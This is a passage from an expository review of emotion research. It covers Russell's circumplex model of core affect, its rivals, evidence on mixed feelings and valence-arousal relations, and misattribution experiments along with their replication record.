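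*Does the Brief Implicit Association Test Measure Semantic or Affective Valence Representations?* (Argaman, Heimer and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with a test that infers attitudes from how quickly people sort items into paired categories. Across three experiments with 1,056 participants, repeated exposure changed felt ratings but not knowledge ratings or test scores. These two tasks therefore seem to measure knowledge of valence rather than feeling. Fazio's original task, which also depends on a match between meanings, probably does too, but neither group tested it.

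### Places, and what ratings measure

Russell's 1974 book with Mehrabian offered evidence that people perceive all kinds of surroundings in affective terms. In 1980 he and Geraldine Pratt arranged eight such terms in a circle: pleasant, exciting, arousing, distressing, unpleasant, gloomy, sleepy and relaxing. The terms describe the place rather than the visitor, so a cheerful person can call a street gloomy. Other researchers have proposed different ways to describe affective quality, including Osgood's three dimensions and a set of distinct emotion categories, and Russell acknowledges that the best description remains uncertain.

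Researchers still use the circle to study places. For *An integrative psychophysiological approach for emotional assessment in outdoor urban settings*, Maninetti, Laureanti and colleagues (2026) had 59 people take a ten-minute walk through a university district in Milan. The participants stopped at seven points and described their experience in a phone app, while sensors recorded their heart activity and skin conductance. Their bodily responses varied with features such as greenery and obstructed views, and their reports broadly agreed with those responses.

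Someone standing in a square can report how they feel or how pleasant the square is, and may not distinguish the two. Much of the research on core affect has the same problem because it relies on ratings. People asked how a picture makes them feel may answer that the picture is sad, especially if they feel very little. Ratings of a thing also depend on what people compare it with. In Russell's example, people rate a loaf of bread as excellent because it is better than other loaves, although receiving it barely changes their mood.

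In *Semantic and Affective Representations of Valence*, Hamzani, Mazar and colleagues (2019) tested whether people's ratings of their feelings also reflect what they know about a stimulus. They showed 72 pictures to 105 students in three groups of 35. One group rated their feelings after careful instructions on the difference between feeling and knowing, another rated their feelings without those instructions, and the third rated the content of the pictures. Ratings from the carefully instructed group predicted facial muscle activity and skin conductance better than content ratings did. Feeling ratings made without the instructions generally fell in between, which suggests that they mix feeling with knowledge. Compared with these ratings, the carefully instructed ratings were most clearly better at predicting facial muscle activity, but no better at predicting skin conductance. The three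 groups did not differ significantly in how well their ratings predicted heart rate.

Ordinary ratings are still useful for ranking pictures from unpleasant to pleasant, because felt and content ratings correlated at 0.97 on first viewing and so give much the same order. Confusing the two matters more when researchers want to know how strong a feeling is, whether it fades, or whether some people feel less than others. It also matters in brain-imaging studies that look for activity matching people's valence ratings, because that activity may reflect what viewers know about a film clip as well as how they feel.

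## The circumplex and its rivals

In 1980, Russell arranged feelings in a circle. Researchers can test this arrangement by asking many people to rate how happy, tense, tired and calm they feel, then checking whether the positions of these words on the circle predict the correlations among the ratings.

### From ratings to a circle

To build a circumplex, researchers ask a few hundred people how well each adjective on a list describes their current state. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating and divide by the spread of that person's ratings. They then correlate the ratings for every pair of adjectives and look for a few underlying dimensions that would reproduce the correlations. If two dimensions are enough, each adjective has a position on a plane, described by its angle, θ, and its distance from the center, *h*. This distance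 is the adjective's loading, which shows how strongly its ratings depend on the two dimensions.

In the ideal case, the correlation between two adjectives is the product of their loadings and the cosine of the angle between them:

r₁₂ = h₁ × h₂ × cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

The cosine comes from the way each adjective combines valence and arousal. An adjective at angle θ contains h cos θ of valence and h sin θ of arousal, plus a remainder of its own, such as measurement error. If valence and arousal are uncorrelated, two adjectives correlate only through the valence and arousal they share, so their correlation is h₁h₂(cos θ₁ cos θ₂ + sin θ₁ sin θ₂), which equals h₁h₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

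Suppose every adjective has a loading of 0.9. "Happy" and "excited" are about 45 degrees apart, so they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.71, or about 0.57. Adjectives 90 degrees apart should correlate at 0, and opposites such as "happy" and "miserable" at −0.81.

Single words rarely have such high loadings. Russell estimated the reliability of a single question at 0.51 for pleasure and 0.32 for arousal, and a loading cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. With loadings of 0.6, the same three correlations would be 0.25, 0 and −0.36. A weak negative correlation between opposites is therefore not evidence against the circle until researchers have allowed for measurement error.

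A circumplex requires two dimensions, and the adjectives must also spread around the circle instead of clustering at the ends of the axes.

### Russell's four tests

Three of Russell's four tests in 1980 concerned the meanings of words. In one, 36 students sorted 28 words into eight categories and then arranged the categories in a circle so that opposites faced each other. Only ten produced exactly the order Russell had predicted, but the median correlation with his order was 0.80. From the sorting he calculated an angle for each word, including 8 degrees for "happy", 49 for "excited", 93 for "tense", 189 for "miserable", 272 for "sleepy" and 316 for "calm".

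Another 34 students grouped the words by similarity, with no mention of a circle, and a computer program turned their judgments into distances on a map. Adding a second dimension reduced the map's misfit from 0.288 to 0.073, while adding a third reduced it only to 0.053. In the last word test, Russell plotted the words by their ratings for pleasure and arousal. Each of the three maps accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the others.

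In the fourth test, Russell asked 343 students to rate how well each of 518 adjectives described their feelings so far that day. Two dimensions explained 45.8 percent of the variation in the 28 words or their nearest synonyms. The words again formed a rough circle, although "sad", "gloomy" and "depressed" moved closer to pure displeasure. Russell attributed part of the unexplained variation to measurement error and to people's habits in using rating scales.

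Russell also pointed out that a correlation between two feelings can reflect either overlapping meanings or how often the feelings occur together. Pleasure and arousal correlated at 0.36 in this sample even though they are different concepts. He suggested that this may be because people are delighted or bored more often than angry or tranquil.

A critic could object that the circle describes vocabulary rather than feeling. Russell accepted a version of this in 1980, when he proposed that people interpret their own states using the same mental map they use for words and faces, and that the feeling results from this interpretation. In his later account, core affect instead exists before anyone labels it. That account can still explain the match between words and feelings, because words for similar feelings will have similar meanings, so the 1980 data fit both accounts.

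The circle is at least not peculiar to English. Yik and Russell (2004), in *On the Relationship Between Circumplexes*, list replications of the two-dimensional model in nine other languages, including Chinese, Estonian, Greek and Japanese. Remington and colleagues (2000), in *Reexamining the Circumplex Model of Affect*, applied a stricter statistical method, designed for circular structures, to 47 published sets of correlations and found that the fit was typically acceptable.

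### Twelve segments

In 2011 Michelle Yik, Russell and James Steiger published a finer version of the circle with 12 segments, arranged like the hours on a clock. They developed it in four studies with 535, 190, 234 and 395 participants. The 395 were Canadian students who described how they had felt at particular moments on two recent days. The table compares the intended angles with those that Yik and Russell report for this group.

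| Segment | Intended angle | Estimated angle |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 0° | 0° |
| Activated pleasure | 30° | 43° |
| Pleasant activation | 60° | 63° |
| Activation | 90° | 92° |
| Unpleasant activation | 120° | 123° |
| Activated displeasure | 150° | 148° |
| Displeasure | 180° | 178° |
| Deactivated displeasure | 210° | 190° |
| Unpleasant deactivation | 240° | 235° |
| Deactivation | 270° | 259° |
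| Pleasant deactivation | 300° | 293° |
| Deactivated pleasure | 330° | 310° |

All 12 segments are in the right order, and the largest errors are 20 degrees. Students' scores on the same scales correlated at only about 0.1 between the two days, so the scales seem to measure passing states rather than temperament.

The number of segments, 12, has no theoretical importance, and Yik (2009), in *Studying Affect Among the Chinese*, calls it a matter of convenience. When 391 students in Hong Kong rated 113 Chinese adjectives, the adjectives fell at many different angles rather than clustering every 45 degrees. Two dimensions explained about 38 percent of the variation in these ratings. The plane therefore summarizes well what the adjectives have in common, but it leaves out much of what single adjectives convey.

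### Turning the axes

In 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed two dimensions that they called positive affect and negative affect. The dimensions include arousal as well as the pleasure and displeasure that their names suggest. The textbook chapter *Dimensional Models* gives "elated" and "enthusiastic" as examples of high positive affect and "drowsy" and "dull" as examples of low positive affect. High negative affect includes "distressed" and "fearful", and low negative affect includes "calm". Watson and Tellegen later renamed the dimensions positive and negative activation.

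These dimensions are the diagonals of Russell's plane. If *v* is valence and *a* is arousal, both in standard units, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives:

positive activation = (a + v) / √2

negative activation = (a − v) / √2

| State | Valence | Arousal | Positive activation | Negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Happy | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Serene | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
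| Lethargic | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Miserable | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distressed | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

The conversion also works in reverse, with valence equal to (positive − negative) / √2 and arousal equal to (positive + negative) / √2. Neither conversion loses information, just as a map shows the same towns whether its grid runs north to south or northeast to southwest.

Robert Thayer's two dimensions, energy (tired to energetic) and tension (calm to tense), lie near the same diagonals. In *Structure of Self-Reported Current Affect*, Yik, Russell and Barrett (1999) compared Russell's, Watson and Tellegen's and Thayer's schemes with a fourth by Randy Larsen and Ed Diener, who divided the plane into eight combinations of pleasantness and activation. In two studies, with 198 and 217 participants, Yik and colleagues found "huge but not perfect overlap" and fitted all four schemes into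 one plane.

The overlap is imperfect partly because the published scales do not lie exactly on the diagonals. Yik notes that in Chinese samples, Thayer's scales lay closer to the arousal axis and Watson and Tellegen's closer to the valence axis. Converting real scores by exactly 45 degrees is therefore only an approximation.

Correlations among feelings cannot show which axes are basic, because any two axes at right angles describe the plane equally well. Watson and Tellegen's supporters therefore turn to personality traits. They argue that the diagonal axes are basic because positive activation correlates with extraversion and negative activation with neuroticism.

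Yik and Russell found some support for this. Among their 395 students, traits such as gregariousness and shyness were related to feelings mainly along a line at about 35 degrees, which is close to positive activation and matches neither valence nor arousal. But the relation was weak (the highest correlation was 0.29), and other traits point in other directions. Yik, Russell and Steiger tested 38 personality scales and found that 29 were significantly related to core affect, but the positions of these scales did not single out one pair of axes.

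Russell prefers valence and arousal as axes because each is a simple idea, while each diagonal axis combines both. This is a reasonable way to choose descriptive terms, but it does not show that the brain computes valence and arousal separately. In 1980 Russell called the choice of axes arbitrary.

### Are pleasure and displeasure opposites?

*Culture, Gender and the Bipolarity of Momentary Affect* (Yik, 2007) defines *bipolarity* as the view that positive and negative feelings are opposite ends of one variable. Many researchers had rejected this view because happiness and sadness often correlate only weakly, and because Watson and Tellegen's two scales are nearly independent.

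In *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, Feldman Barrett and Russell (1998) explain why those scales are independent. Multiplying a + v by a − v gives a² − v². In standard units, a² and v² have the same average, so the correlation between a + v and a − v must be exactly zero. The same is true of any two standardized variables, such as height and weight. The scales are independent because of how researchers constructed them, so their independence is not evidence for or against the view that pleasure and displeasure are opposites.

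In practice the correlation is not quite zero. After correcting for some sources of measurement error, several research groups estimated it at −0.43 to −0.58. On the plane, these values correspond to angles of about 115 to 125 degrees instead of 90. This fits Yik's observation that the scales lie closer to the valence axis than their design implies.

Feldman Barrett and Russell argue that, for a fair test, researchers must choose true opposites, cover the full range of pleasant and unpleasant words, and take arousal into account. "Elated" is the opposite of "depressed", for example, but not of "tense". Their first study, with 129 participants, met these conditions and used several response formats to estimate measurement error. The estimated correlation was −0.92 between pleasant and unpleasant feelings and −0.84 between activation and deactivation. Donald Green and colleagues had similarly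 found in 1993 that correcting for error changed the correlation between happiness and sadness from −0.25 to −0.84.

The correlation between reports of opposite feelings also depends on the format of the questions. Russell and Carroll (1999) showed that bipolarity does not always imply a correlation of −1. Suppose valence follows a bell curve and people report it on two scales, one from "not at all happy" to "extremely happy" and the other from "not at all sad" to "extremely sad". Everyone on the pleasant side answers "not at all sad", however happy they are, and everyone on the unpleasant side answers "not at all happy". The correlation between the two scales is then about −0.47, even with no measurement error.

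This example also suggests a better test than the size of a correlation, which is to check whether anyone scores above zero on both scales at once. Nobody should if happiness and sadness are opposite ends of one variable.

### Separate systems for good and bad

John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed in 1994 that people evaluate the good and bad sides of things through two separate processes. One can increase while the other decreases, either can change alone, or both can increase together. In their *evaluative space model*, the positive process is slightly stronger when there is little to react to, which encourages exploration, and the negative process grows faster as events become more intense. On a single scale from bad to good, someone indifferent to a job offer and someone torn about it could both answer "neutral", although only the second has strong reasons on both sides.

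Russell can accept that separate processes underlie good and bad feelings, just as a bath can have separate hot and cold taps but only one temperature. Cacioppo and colleagues themselves conceded in 1997 that feelings may well be bipolar even if separate neural processes produce them. But if the brain processes good and bad separately, a single value for valence describes their combined effect, not the neural state that produces it.

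### Mixed feelings

People sometimes report feeling nervous and enthusiastic before a performance. The circumplex can explain this, because someone with neutral valence and high arousal scores high on both of Watson and Tellegen's scales. Feeling happy and sad together is harder to explain, since these states differ mainly in valence.

In 2001 Jeff Larsen, Peter McGraw and John Cacioppo tested whether people feel happy and sad at the same time in bittersweet situations. They surveyed people before or after they watched *Life Is Beautiful*, a film in which a father uses humor to shield his son from the horror of a concentration camp. Ten percent of those surveyed before the film and 44 percent of those surveyed afterward reported feeling both happy and sad. Students were also more likely to report both feelings on the day they graduated or moved out of their dormitories than on an ordinary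 day. Most people in ordinary situations reported only one of the two, so the researchers concluded that feelings are usually but not always bipolar.

Larsen and McGraw ran six studies, published in 2011, to test whether these reports could be explained by rapid switching between the two feelings or by participants being asked about both. In three studies, participants reported their happiness and sadness continuously while watching a clip, and they reported both at once more often during a bittersweet clip than during a control clip. In the other three, participants described their feelings in their own words, and more of them mentioned both after the bittersweet clip. The results were similar when the researchers said they did not expect mixed emotions, and among people who had not believed such emotions were possible.

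Other studies have found similar results. A 2015 meta-analysis of 63 studies by Raul Berrios and colleagues found that bittersweet situations and similar methods increased mixed emotions by about 0.77 standard deviations on average.

Russell replied in 2017 that people can perceive opposite qualities at the same time but have only one core affect at a time. A graduate can see that the degree is wonderful and that losing daily contact with friends is sad, while feeling, say, mildly pleasant and highly aroused. When asked about happiness and sadness, the graduate reports both. Russell's theory also allows the graduate's experience to resemble the scripts for both emotions at once. His view is therefore compatible with mixed emotions, but not with feeling pleasure and displeasure simultaneously.

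Russell's reply is consistent with the evidence that people can judge something unpleasant without feeling much displeasure. It also explains why mixed reports usually come from situations with both good and bad aspects. Its weakness is that it can accommodate almost any self-report, because if someone insists on having felt pleasure and displeasure at once, Russell can always say that one of the feelings was a perception of affective quality.

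Researchers could test the reply by giving the Haifa group's instructions on feeling and knowing to people in a bittersweet situation. If Russell is right, reports of simultaneous pleasure and displeasure should become rare. If they remain common, that would count against his hypothesis that people have one core affect at a time. Continuous ratings alone cannot settle the question, because someone who switches quickly between pleasure and displeasure may not update both ratings in time.

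Brain imaging has also not settled whether people can feel pleasure and displeasure at the same time. In 2024 Anthony Vaccaro and colleagues scanned people watching a bittersweet animated film and compared the scans with the viewers' later reports of when they had felt positive, negative or mixed. During mixed feelings, the anterior cingulate cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions toward the front of the brain, showed distinctive patterns of activity. This suggests that mixed feelings are more than quick alternation between positive and negative ones. But the patterns could come either from feeling pleasure and displeasure together or from one feeling combined with conflicting judgments.

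People report feeling happy and sad together, and on present evidence, neither switching between the two feelings nor the wording of the questions explains all of these reports. It is still unclear whether people feel opposite valences at the same moment.

### Is arousal independent of valence?

In the circumplex, valence and arousal are separate dimensions, but strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings often seem more arousing than neutral ones. If arousal increased equally with pleasure and displeasure, a graph of arousal against valence would be V-shaped. The correlation would be zero because the two halves cancel out, even though arousal would depend on valence. A zero correlation therefore does not show that the two dimensions are independent.

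Peter Kuppens, Russell, Barrett and Francis Tuerlinckx tested six possible relations between valence and arousal in 2013, using eight datasets of 80 to 1,417 participants each. On average they found a weak V, in which arousal rose as feelings became either more pleasant or more unpleasant. Individuals differed greatly, however, and they doubted that any fixed law connects the two dimensions. The shape also varies between societies. When 8,590 people in 33 societies described a remembered moment, arousal increased with pleasure but not with displeasure in the combined data. Valence explained 5 percent of the variation in arousal in Finland and 43 percent in Beijing.

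Assaf Kron and colleagues asked people to rate their pleasant and unpleasant feelings about pictures on separate scales. In 2013 they reported that the sum of the two ratings captured most of what arousal ratings measured. On this view, "arousal" is largely another name for the strength of a pleasant or unpleasant feeling.

Their result may hold for emotional pictures but not for feelings in general. Pictures seldom produce strong but calm pleasure, which would separate the intensity of valence from arousal. In reports of everyday feelings, the estimated correlation between felt activation and the intensity of valence averages only 0.21, even after correction for measurement error. Valence and arousal can therefore be distinguished, but studies that use only exciting or disturbing pictures may not separate them.

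### More dimensions

Johnny Fontaine and colleagues argued in 2007 that two dimensions are not enough. They asked speakers of English, French and Dutch how likely each of 144 features, such as sweating or wanting to flee, would be when someone used each of 24 emotion words. They found four dimensions, which were, in order of importance, pleasantness, power (or control), arousal and unpredictability. Power helps distinguish anger from fear, and unpredictability distinguishes surprise from most other emotions.

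Russell can accept this result as a description of emotion words. The 144 features included appraisals, bodily changes and actions, so the study covered whole emotional episodes, not only how people feel. He excludes power from core affect for the same reason he dropped dominance. In his 1980 article, he had already said that such additional dimensions concern the causes or consequences of an emotion.

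This defense does not work against tension, because people can feel tense for no known reason. The circumplex treats tension as a mixture of displeasure and arousal, and energy as a mixture of pleasure and arousal. If so, the two should correlate strongly once valence is removed from both, because only arousal would remain. Ulrich Schimmack and Rainer Reisenzein tested this prediction in 2002, did not find the expected correlation, and concluded that energy and tension are two kinds of activation.

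Yik, Russell and Barrett fitted Thayer's scales into the two-dimensional plane, which is evidence against treating tension as a separate dimension. But the overlap was imperfect, and a two-dimensional model can fit well overall while missing a smaller third dimension. Tension is a stronger candidate for a missing part of core affect than power or unpredictability.

### Many categories

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner replaced the few dimensions with many categories. In a 2017 study, 853 people watched some of 2,185 short videos. Some viewers chose from a list of emotion names, some described their reactions freely, and others rated the videos on dimensions such as valence and arousal. Cowen and Keltner found 27 distinguishable varieties of reported experience, including amusement, awe, disgust and nostalgia. The boundaries between these varieties were gradual, and category names captured the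 reports better than valence and arousal did.

The study is good evidence that two dimensions leave out much of what people say about their reactions. It is weaker evidence for 27 basic emotions, because the reports also reflect what the videos showed. A viewer who reports "craving" after a video of a steaming dish and "fear" after one of a spider is describing the object as well as the feeling. Russell holds that core affect is only one part of an emotional episode, so he expects reports about whole episodes to vary in more than two ways. To refute his account of core affect, researchers would have to show that such differences remain in the simple feeling after setting aside what it is about.

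### Fear and anger in the same place

The circumplex's clearest limit is that it barely separates fear from anger, as Russell admits. He told Scarantino that it shows what different emotions have in common, "but not what is unique to a specific emotion".

Under the formula, if "afraid" and "angry" had the same angle and loading, they would have to correlate equally with every other word on the circle. But in Russell's own 1980 data, people distinguished them. When he allowed five dimensions instead of two, "angry" and "annoyed" formed one group, while "afraid", "alarmed" and "astonished" belonged to another. The three extra dimensions explained a further 13.1 percent of the variation. The five groups were still related, and they formed a rough circle when Russell analyzed them again, but that circle could not capture the distinctions among them.

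A single emotion word can also cover distant points on the circle, as "fear" does in Alice's case. Knowing her exact position on the circle would not show whether she is afraid.

In the interview, Russell said that fear and anger differ in what usually triggers them and in what people usually do, neither of which appears on the circle. Two people may have the same unpleasant, agitated feeling, but one may attribute it to a threat and the other to an insult, and they may then act quite differently.

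## Attributed affect: linking a feeling to an object, rightly or wrongly

Blaming an agitated feeling on a threat or an insult turns it into attributed affect, for which Russell sets three conditions:

1. The person's core affect changes.
2. There is an object, real or imagined.
3. The person attributes the change to that object.

Each condition is necessary, and the three together are sufficient. Someone who recognizes that a tune is joyful but feels no different has only perceived its affective quality. Someone who feels low for no apparent reason is in a mood. Someone who feels tense while talking to a friend has no attributed affect toward the friend unless they link the tension to that person.

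The definition covers many feelings that few people would call emotions, such as enjoying a new tune or feeling uncomfortable in the heat. It also covers sympathy for a friend and regret at missing a flight by five minutes. According to Russell, attributed affect directs attention and action toward the object and is the main way people learn the object's affective quality.

### Automatic links and deliberate searches

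Attribution is automatic when the feeling and its likely cause are both obvious, as with Alice and the bear. Alice doesn't need a theory of how bears cause distress, just as someone can learn that a button starts a motor without knowing how the motor works.

Sometimes a feeling is obvious but its cause is not, as with the person who cried for ten hours and then tried to work out why. People then look for an event from about the right time that they already regard as upsetting. Other clues narrow the search. Someone who feels nauseous suspects an unfamiliar food, and someone in pain examines the part that hurts. Russell admits that there is little evidence about what starts such a search. It may be large and sudden changes in core affect, or any departure from neutral.

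In other cases the object is obvious, but how much it contributes to the feeling is unclear. Suppose a man has a bad meeting with his manager and comes home to a noisy child. Psychologists have described anger at the child as *displacement*, in which a person redirects anger from a dangerous target to a safer one. Russell suggests that the man may simply be unable to tell how much of his distress comes from each source. He blames the child for all of it while he attends to the child, but blames the child less if he thinks about the meeting again.

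Attribution can therefore give an object to a feeling that had none. Suppose a woman is tense from too much coffee but has not noticed the cause. When she opens an email from a colleague, her tension seems to be about the email, although her valence and arousal need not have changed. She may also judge the email more hostile than she otherwise would, which makes it a more convincing explanation for her tension.

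### The argument from misattribution

The woman with the email has made a *misattribution*, since she has attributed her core affect to an object that did not cause it. Such mistakes are the basis of an argument about core affect itself:

1. Core affect carries no label of its cause.
2. People therefore have to infer the cause.
3. They sometimes infer the wrong one.
4. So being about something is an addition to core affect and not a part of it.

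The claim that core affect carries no label identifying its cause is plausible, because people can feel worse without being able to tell why. Nausea does point toward food, but as with pain, the direction comes from the bodily sensation rather than the displeasure.

People infer the cause of a feeling only if "infer" includes automatic processes. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, argues that people by default take a feeling to be about whatever they are attending to, which requires no conscious reasoning. Feelings influence judgments more when people are short of time, which would be odd if people first had to work out where the feelings came from. They need to think about causes mainly to *discount* a feeling, or set it aside as irrelevant.

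Even if people often infer the wrong cause of a feeling, that does not prove the feeling began without an object. An audience that hears a ventriloquist's voice as coming from the dummy is wrong about the sound's location, but this does not show that they first heard a sound with no location. The argument also needs cases in which core affect has no object, such as waking up feeling wretched, and evidence that a feeling stays the same when its object changes. Moods provide such cases, but experimenters have rarely looked for that evidence. Most of their work concerns whether people make these mistakes at all.

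### Adrenaline and a suspension bridge

In 1962 Schachter and Singer told 184 male students that they were testing how a vitamin affected vision. They injected most of the students with adrenaline and the rest with salt water. They told some of those who received adrenaline to expect its real effects, such as a pounding heart, told others to expect false symptoms, such as numb feet, and told the rest nothing. Each student then waited with an accomplice, who either clowned around or became angry about an insulting questionnaire. Schachter and Singer predicted that students with no explanation for their arousal would take on the accomplice's mood.

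They scored the students' reports by subtracting anger from happiness. With the clowning accomplice, students who knew what to expect averaged 0.98, and those who had heard nothing about side effects averaged 1.78, which fits the prediction. But students who received salt water averaged 1.61, which was not significantly different from 1.78. With the angry accomplice, all groups reported more happiness than anger.

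In another 1962 experiment, Schachter and Ladd Wheeler showed people a comic film after an injection of adrenaline, salt water or a drug that reduces arousal. They concluded that both experiments supported the theory. *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened*, a 2019 post on the blog Replication Index, points out that the difference between adrenaline and salt water was again not significant. In 1979 Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo found that adrenaline did not make people happier around a cheerful accomplice. The same year, Christina Maslach used hypnosis to produce unexplained arousal and found that it tended to feel unpleasant whatever the accomplice's mood.

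Other results are more favorable. Researchers gave 26 men either adrenaline or salt water before showing them a series of film clips. Adrenaline increased the fear the men expressed during frightening clips, but not their anger during clips meant to provoke it. In *Construct Accessibility and the Misattribution of Arousal* (1994), people encountered positive, negative or neutral concepts and then exercised or sat still. Those who rated their emotions some time after exercising, when the exercise no longer seemed to explain their arousal, gave ratings in line with the concepts.

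Together these experiments suggest that arousal can intensify some emotions, but not that people can experience the same arousal as joy or anger depending on who they are with. Russell's account does not need that stronger claim, only that people can be wrong about what made them feel as they do. In his account, core affect is already pleasant or unpleasant before a person attributes it to anything, so a cheerful companion should not turn distress into joy merely by offering an explanation.

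Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron tested the idea in a field experiment in 1974. A female interviewer approached men on a high, swaying suspension bridge in Canada or on a low, solid bridge nearby. She asked them to write a short story about a picture and offered her telephone number in case they wanted to know more about the study. Of the men who accepted the number, 9 of 18 from the high bridge called her, compared with 2 of 16 from the low one. The stories from the high bridge also contained more sexual imagery. Dutton and Aron concluded that the men on the high bridge had mistaken some of their fear for attraction.

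Men who choose to cross a frightening bridge may also be more willing to telephone a stranger, so Dutton and Aron compared men on the high bridge with men who had crossed it and rested. They again found more calls from those on the bridge. But the original comparison involved only 11 callers. In 1979, Douglas Kenrick and colleagues failed to produce the effect with frightening situations in the laboratory. Gregory White and colleagues found in 1981 that exercise made men like an attractive woman more and an unattractive woman less, which suggests that arousal strengthens an existing reaction.

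In a 1998 meta-analysis, Craig Foster and colleagues found that arousal increases attraction on average. The effect was stronger when the source of the arousal was unclear, as misattribution predicts, but it also occurred when the source was obvious. Misattribution cannot be the whole explanation, because people who know why they are aroused have not mistaken the cause.

### Sad moods and satisfaction with life

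Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore studied moods instead of adrenaline. In one experiment in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), 61 students described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail while in a small, dark, soundproofed room. Some heard beforehand that the room made people tense and depressed, some that it made people elated, and others nothing about it. They then rated their satisfaction with life, with 11 as the highest score. A control group did not recall an event.

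| Event recalled | Told that the room makes people tense | Told nothing | Told that the room makes people elated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 9.6 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Sad | 8.6 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| None | – | 8.9 | – |

Recalling a sad event lowered students' life satisfaction from 8.9 to 5.7, but not among those who could blame the room for their feelings. Sad memories alone cannot explain this difference, because those students had also just recalled something sad. Schwarz and Clore concluded that students used their current feeling as information about their lives, but stopped when they thought it came from something else.

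The table's other results are weaker. Schwarz also points to the drop from 5.7 to 4.4, and argues that a sad feeling seems more informative to people who have it in a supposedly cheerful room. But that drop was not significant by the table's statistical test. Happy memories had no significant effect either. With 61 people in seven groups, each average comes from about nine people.

In their second experiment, Schwarz and Clore had an interviewer telephone 84 people on sunny or rainy days. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that the sunny days were the first of spring, after a long gray spell, and that the interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town. People reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. That question reminded people called on rainy days of a likely reason for their gloom,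 and they then reported being about as satisfied as everyone else.

The effect of the weather was implausibly large. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) puts it at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is more than the difference of about 1.5 points between recently married and recently widowed people. Simonsohn also reports that the weather made almost no difference to life satisfaction in an Australian survey with 90,000 observations. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no effect in a sample of nearly a million Americans, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

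Some analyses do find that weather affects reported life satisfaction. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad (2017), in *The Impact of Daily Weather Conditions on Life Satisfaction*, report a statistically significant effect in two large Canadian health surveys, and economists using panel data have estimated an effect comparable to that of acquiring a mild disability. But weather is a poor test of the theory because it hardly seems to change how people feel. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, notes that researchers have mostly failed to detect any influence on mood. Schwarz objected to Simonsohn that the 1983 study was about misattributed moods and that the large surveys did not measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that the surveys do not refute the theory.

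Experiments that change mood directly are a better test. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes nine such experiments, published by Stevie Yap and colleagues in 2017. Their samples were five to ten times as large as those in the original studies, which had about 11 people per group. Most of the nine found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction. The combined estimate was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average effect in the original studies.

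Lucas adds that the earlier effects, typically 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, were too large to believe. In such an experiment, the sad memory changes mood, which then changes the judgment. If the memory lowers mood by 1 standard deviation, and each standard deviation drop in mood lowers reported satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, satisfaction should fall by only 0.3 standard deviations. Yet the reported effects on satisfaction were at least as large as the usual effects on mood.

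Given these replications, misattribution of mood is hard to test with questions about life satisfaction. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, researchers need about 700 people in each of two groups. To show that the effect disappears when people can attribute their mood to something else, such as the room, they need about 1,400 in each of four groups. Schwarz and Clore's finding that sad students could discount their mood may be correct, but an experiment with nine people per group is very weak evidence for it.

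Later studies fit the pattern of the 1983 experiments. Schwarz, Servay and Kumpf reported in 1985 that a frightening message did not change people's attitudes if they thought a pill had agitated them, and had more influence than usual if they thought the pill was a tranquilizer. James Olson and Neal Roese found in 1995 that people who laughed at comic monologues rated them funnier if they had been told that the laboratory would probably dampen their amusement. But these studies date from a period when small samples made the life-satisfaction findings look so strong.

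### Pictures and Chinese characters

In 2005 Keith Payne and colleagues turned misattribution into a method for measuring attitudes, the *affect misattribution procedure*. Participants see a pleasant or unpleasant picture for 75 milliseconds and then, briefly, a Chinese character they cannot read. They say whether the character is more or less pleasant than average. In six experiments, participants rated the characters as more pleasant after pleasant pictures, even when the researchers had warned them not to let the pictures influence them. When the pictures showed politicians, the answers were strongly related to how participants intended to vote.

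The effect is much easier to reproduce than the effect of weather, but researchers disagree about its cause. Yoav Bar-Anan and Brian Nosek reported in 2012 that it was larger among people who said afterward that they had deliberately rated the pictures instead of the characters. Payne and colleagues replied that these people had made up this explanation after the fact. Sean Hughes and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking after every character whether the picture had influenced the rating. They reported in 2023 that the effect came largely from people who often noticed the influence. Those people may still have been unable to stop it, but when they knew that a picture had swayed their judgment, they had not mistaken the source of their reaction.

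The procedure may not involve core affect. Seeing a picture of a snarling dog for 75 milliseconds may bring the idea "bad" to mind without making anyone feel worse. Christophe Blaison and colleagues argued in 2012 that participants misattribute such ideas rather than feelings. This resembles the Haifa group's finding that two other rapid tests measure knowledge of valence. Results from the procedure are therefore good evidence that people confuse the sources of their evaluations, but weaker evidence that they misattribute core affect.

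### Guilt or anger

Misattribution experiments mostly test whether people can mistake the cause of a feeling. Russell also needs evidence that attribution helps determine which emotional episode occurs. He regards an experiment Roland Neumann published in 2000 as the most direct evidence available at the time. Neumann first gave people a task that inclined them to attribute events either to themselves or to something external. They then faced an unpleasant situation in which it was unclear who was at fault. Those inclined to attribute events to themselves were more likely to feel guilty, while those inclined toward external causes were more likely to feel angry.

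Neumann changed the attributions before the event, which is the strength of this design. Many other researchers have only asked guilty and angry people for their explanations, which people may adjust to match what they already feel. But the task may have influenced more than the attribution of core affect. Deciding that "I caused this" is also an appraisal of blame, and blame is part of what people mean by guilt. The experiment supports the idea that explanations shape emotion, but it does not isolate the step that links a feeling to an object. It is also a single study that used priming, and priming effects on behavior and judgment have often failed to replicate since.

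### Uncertainty about the object

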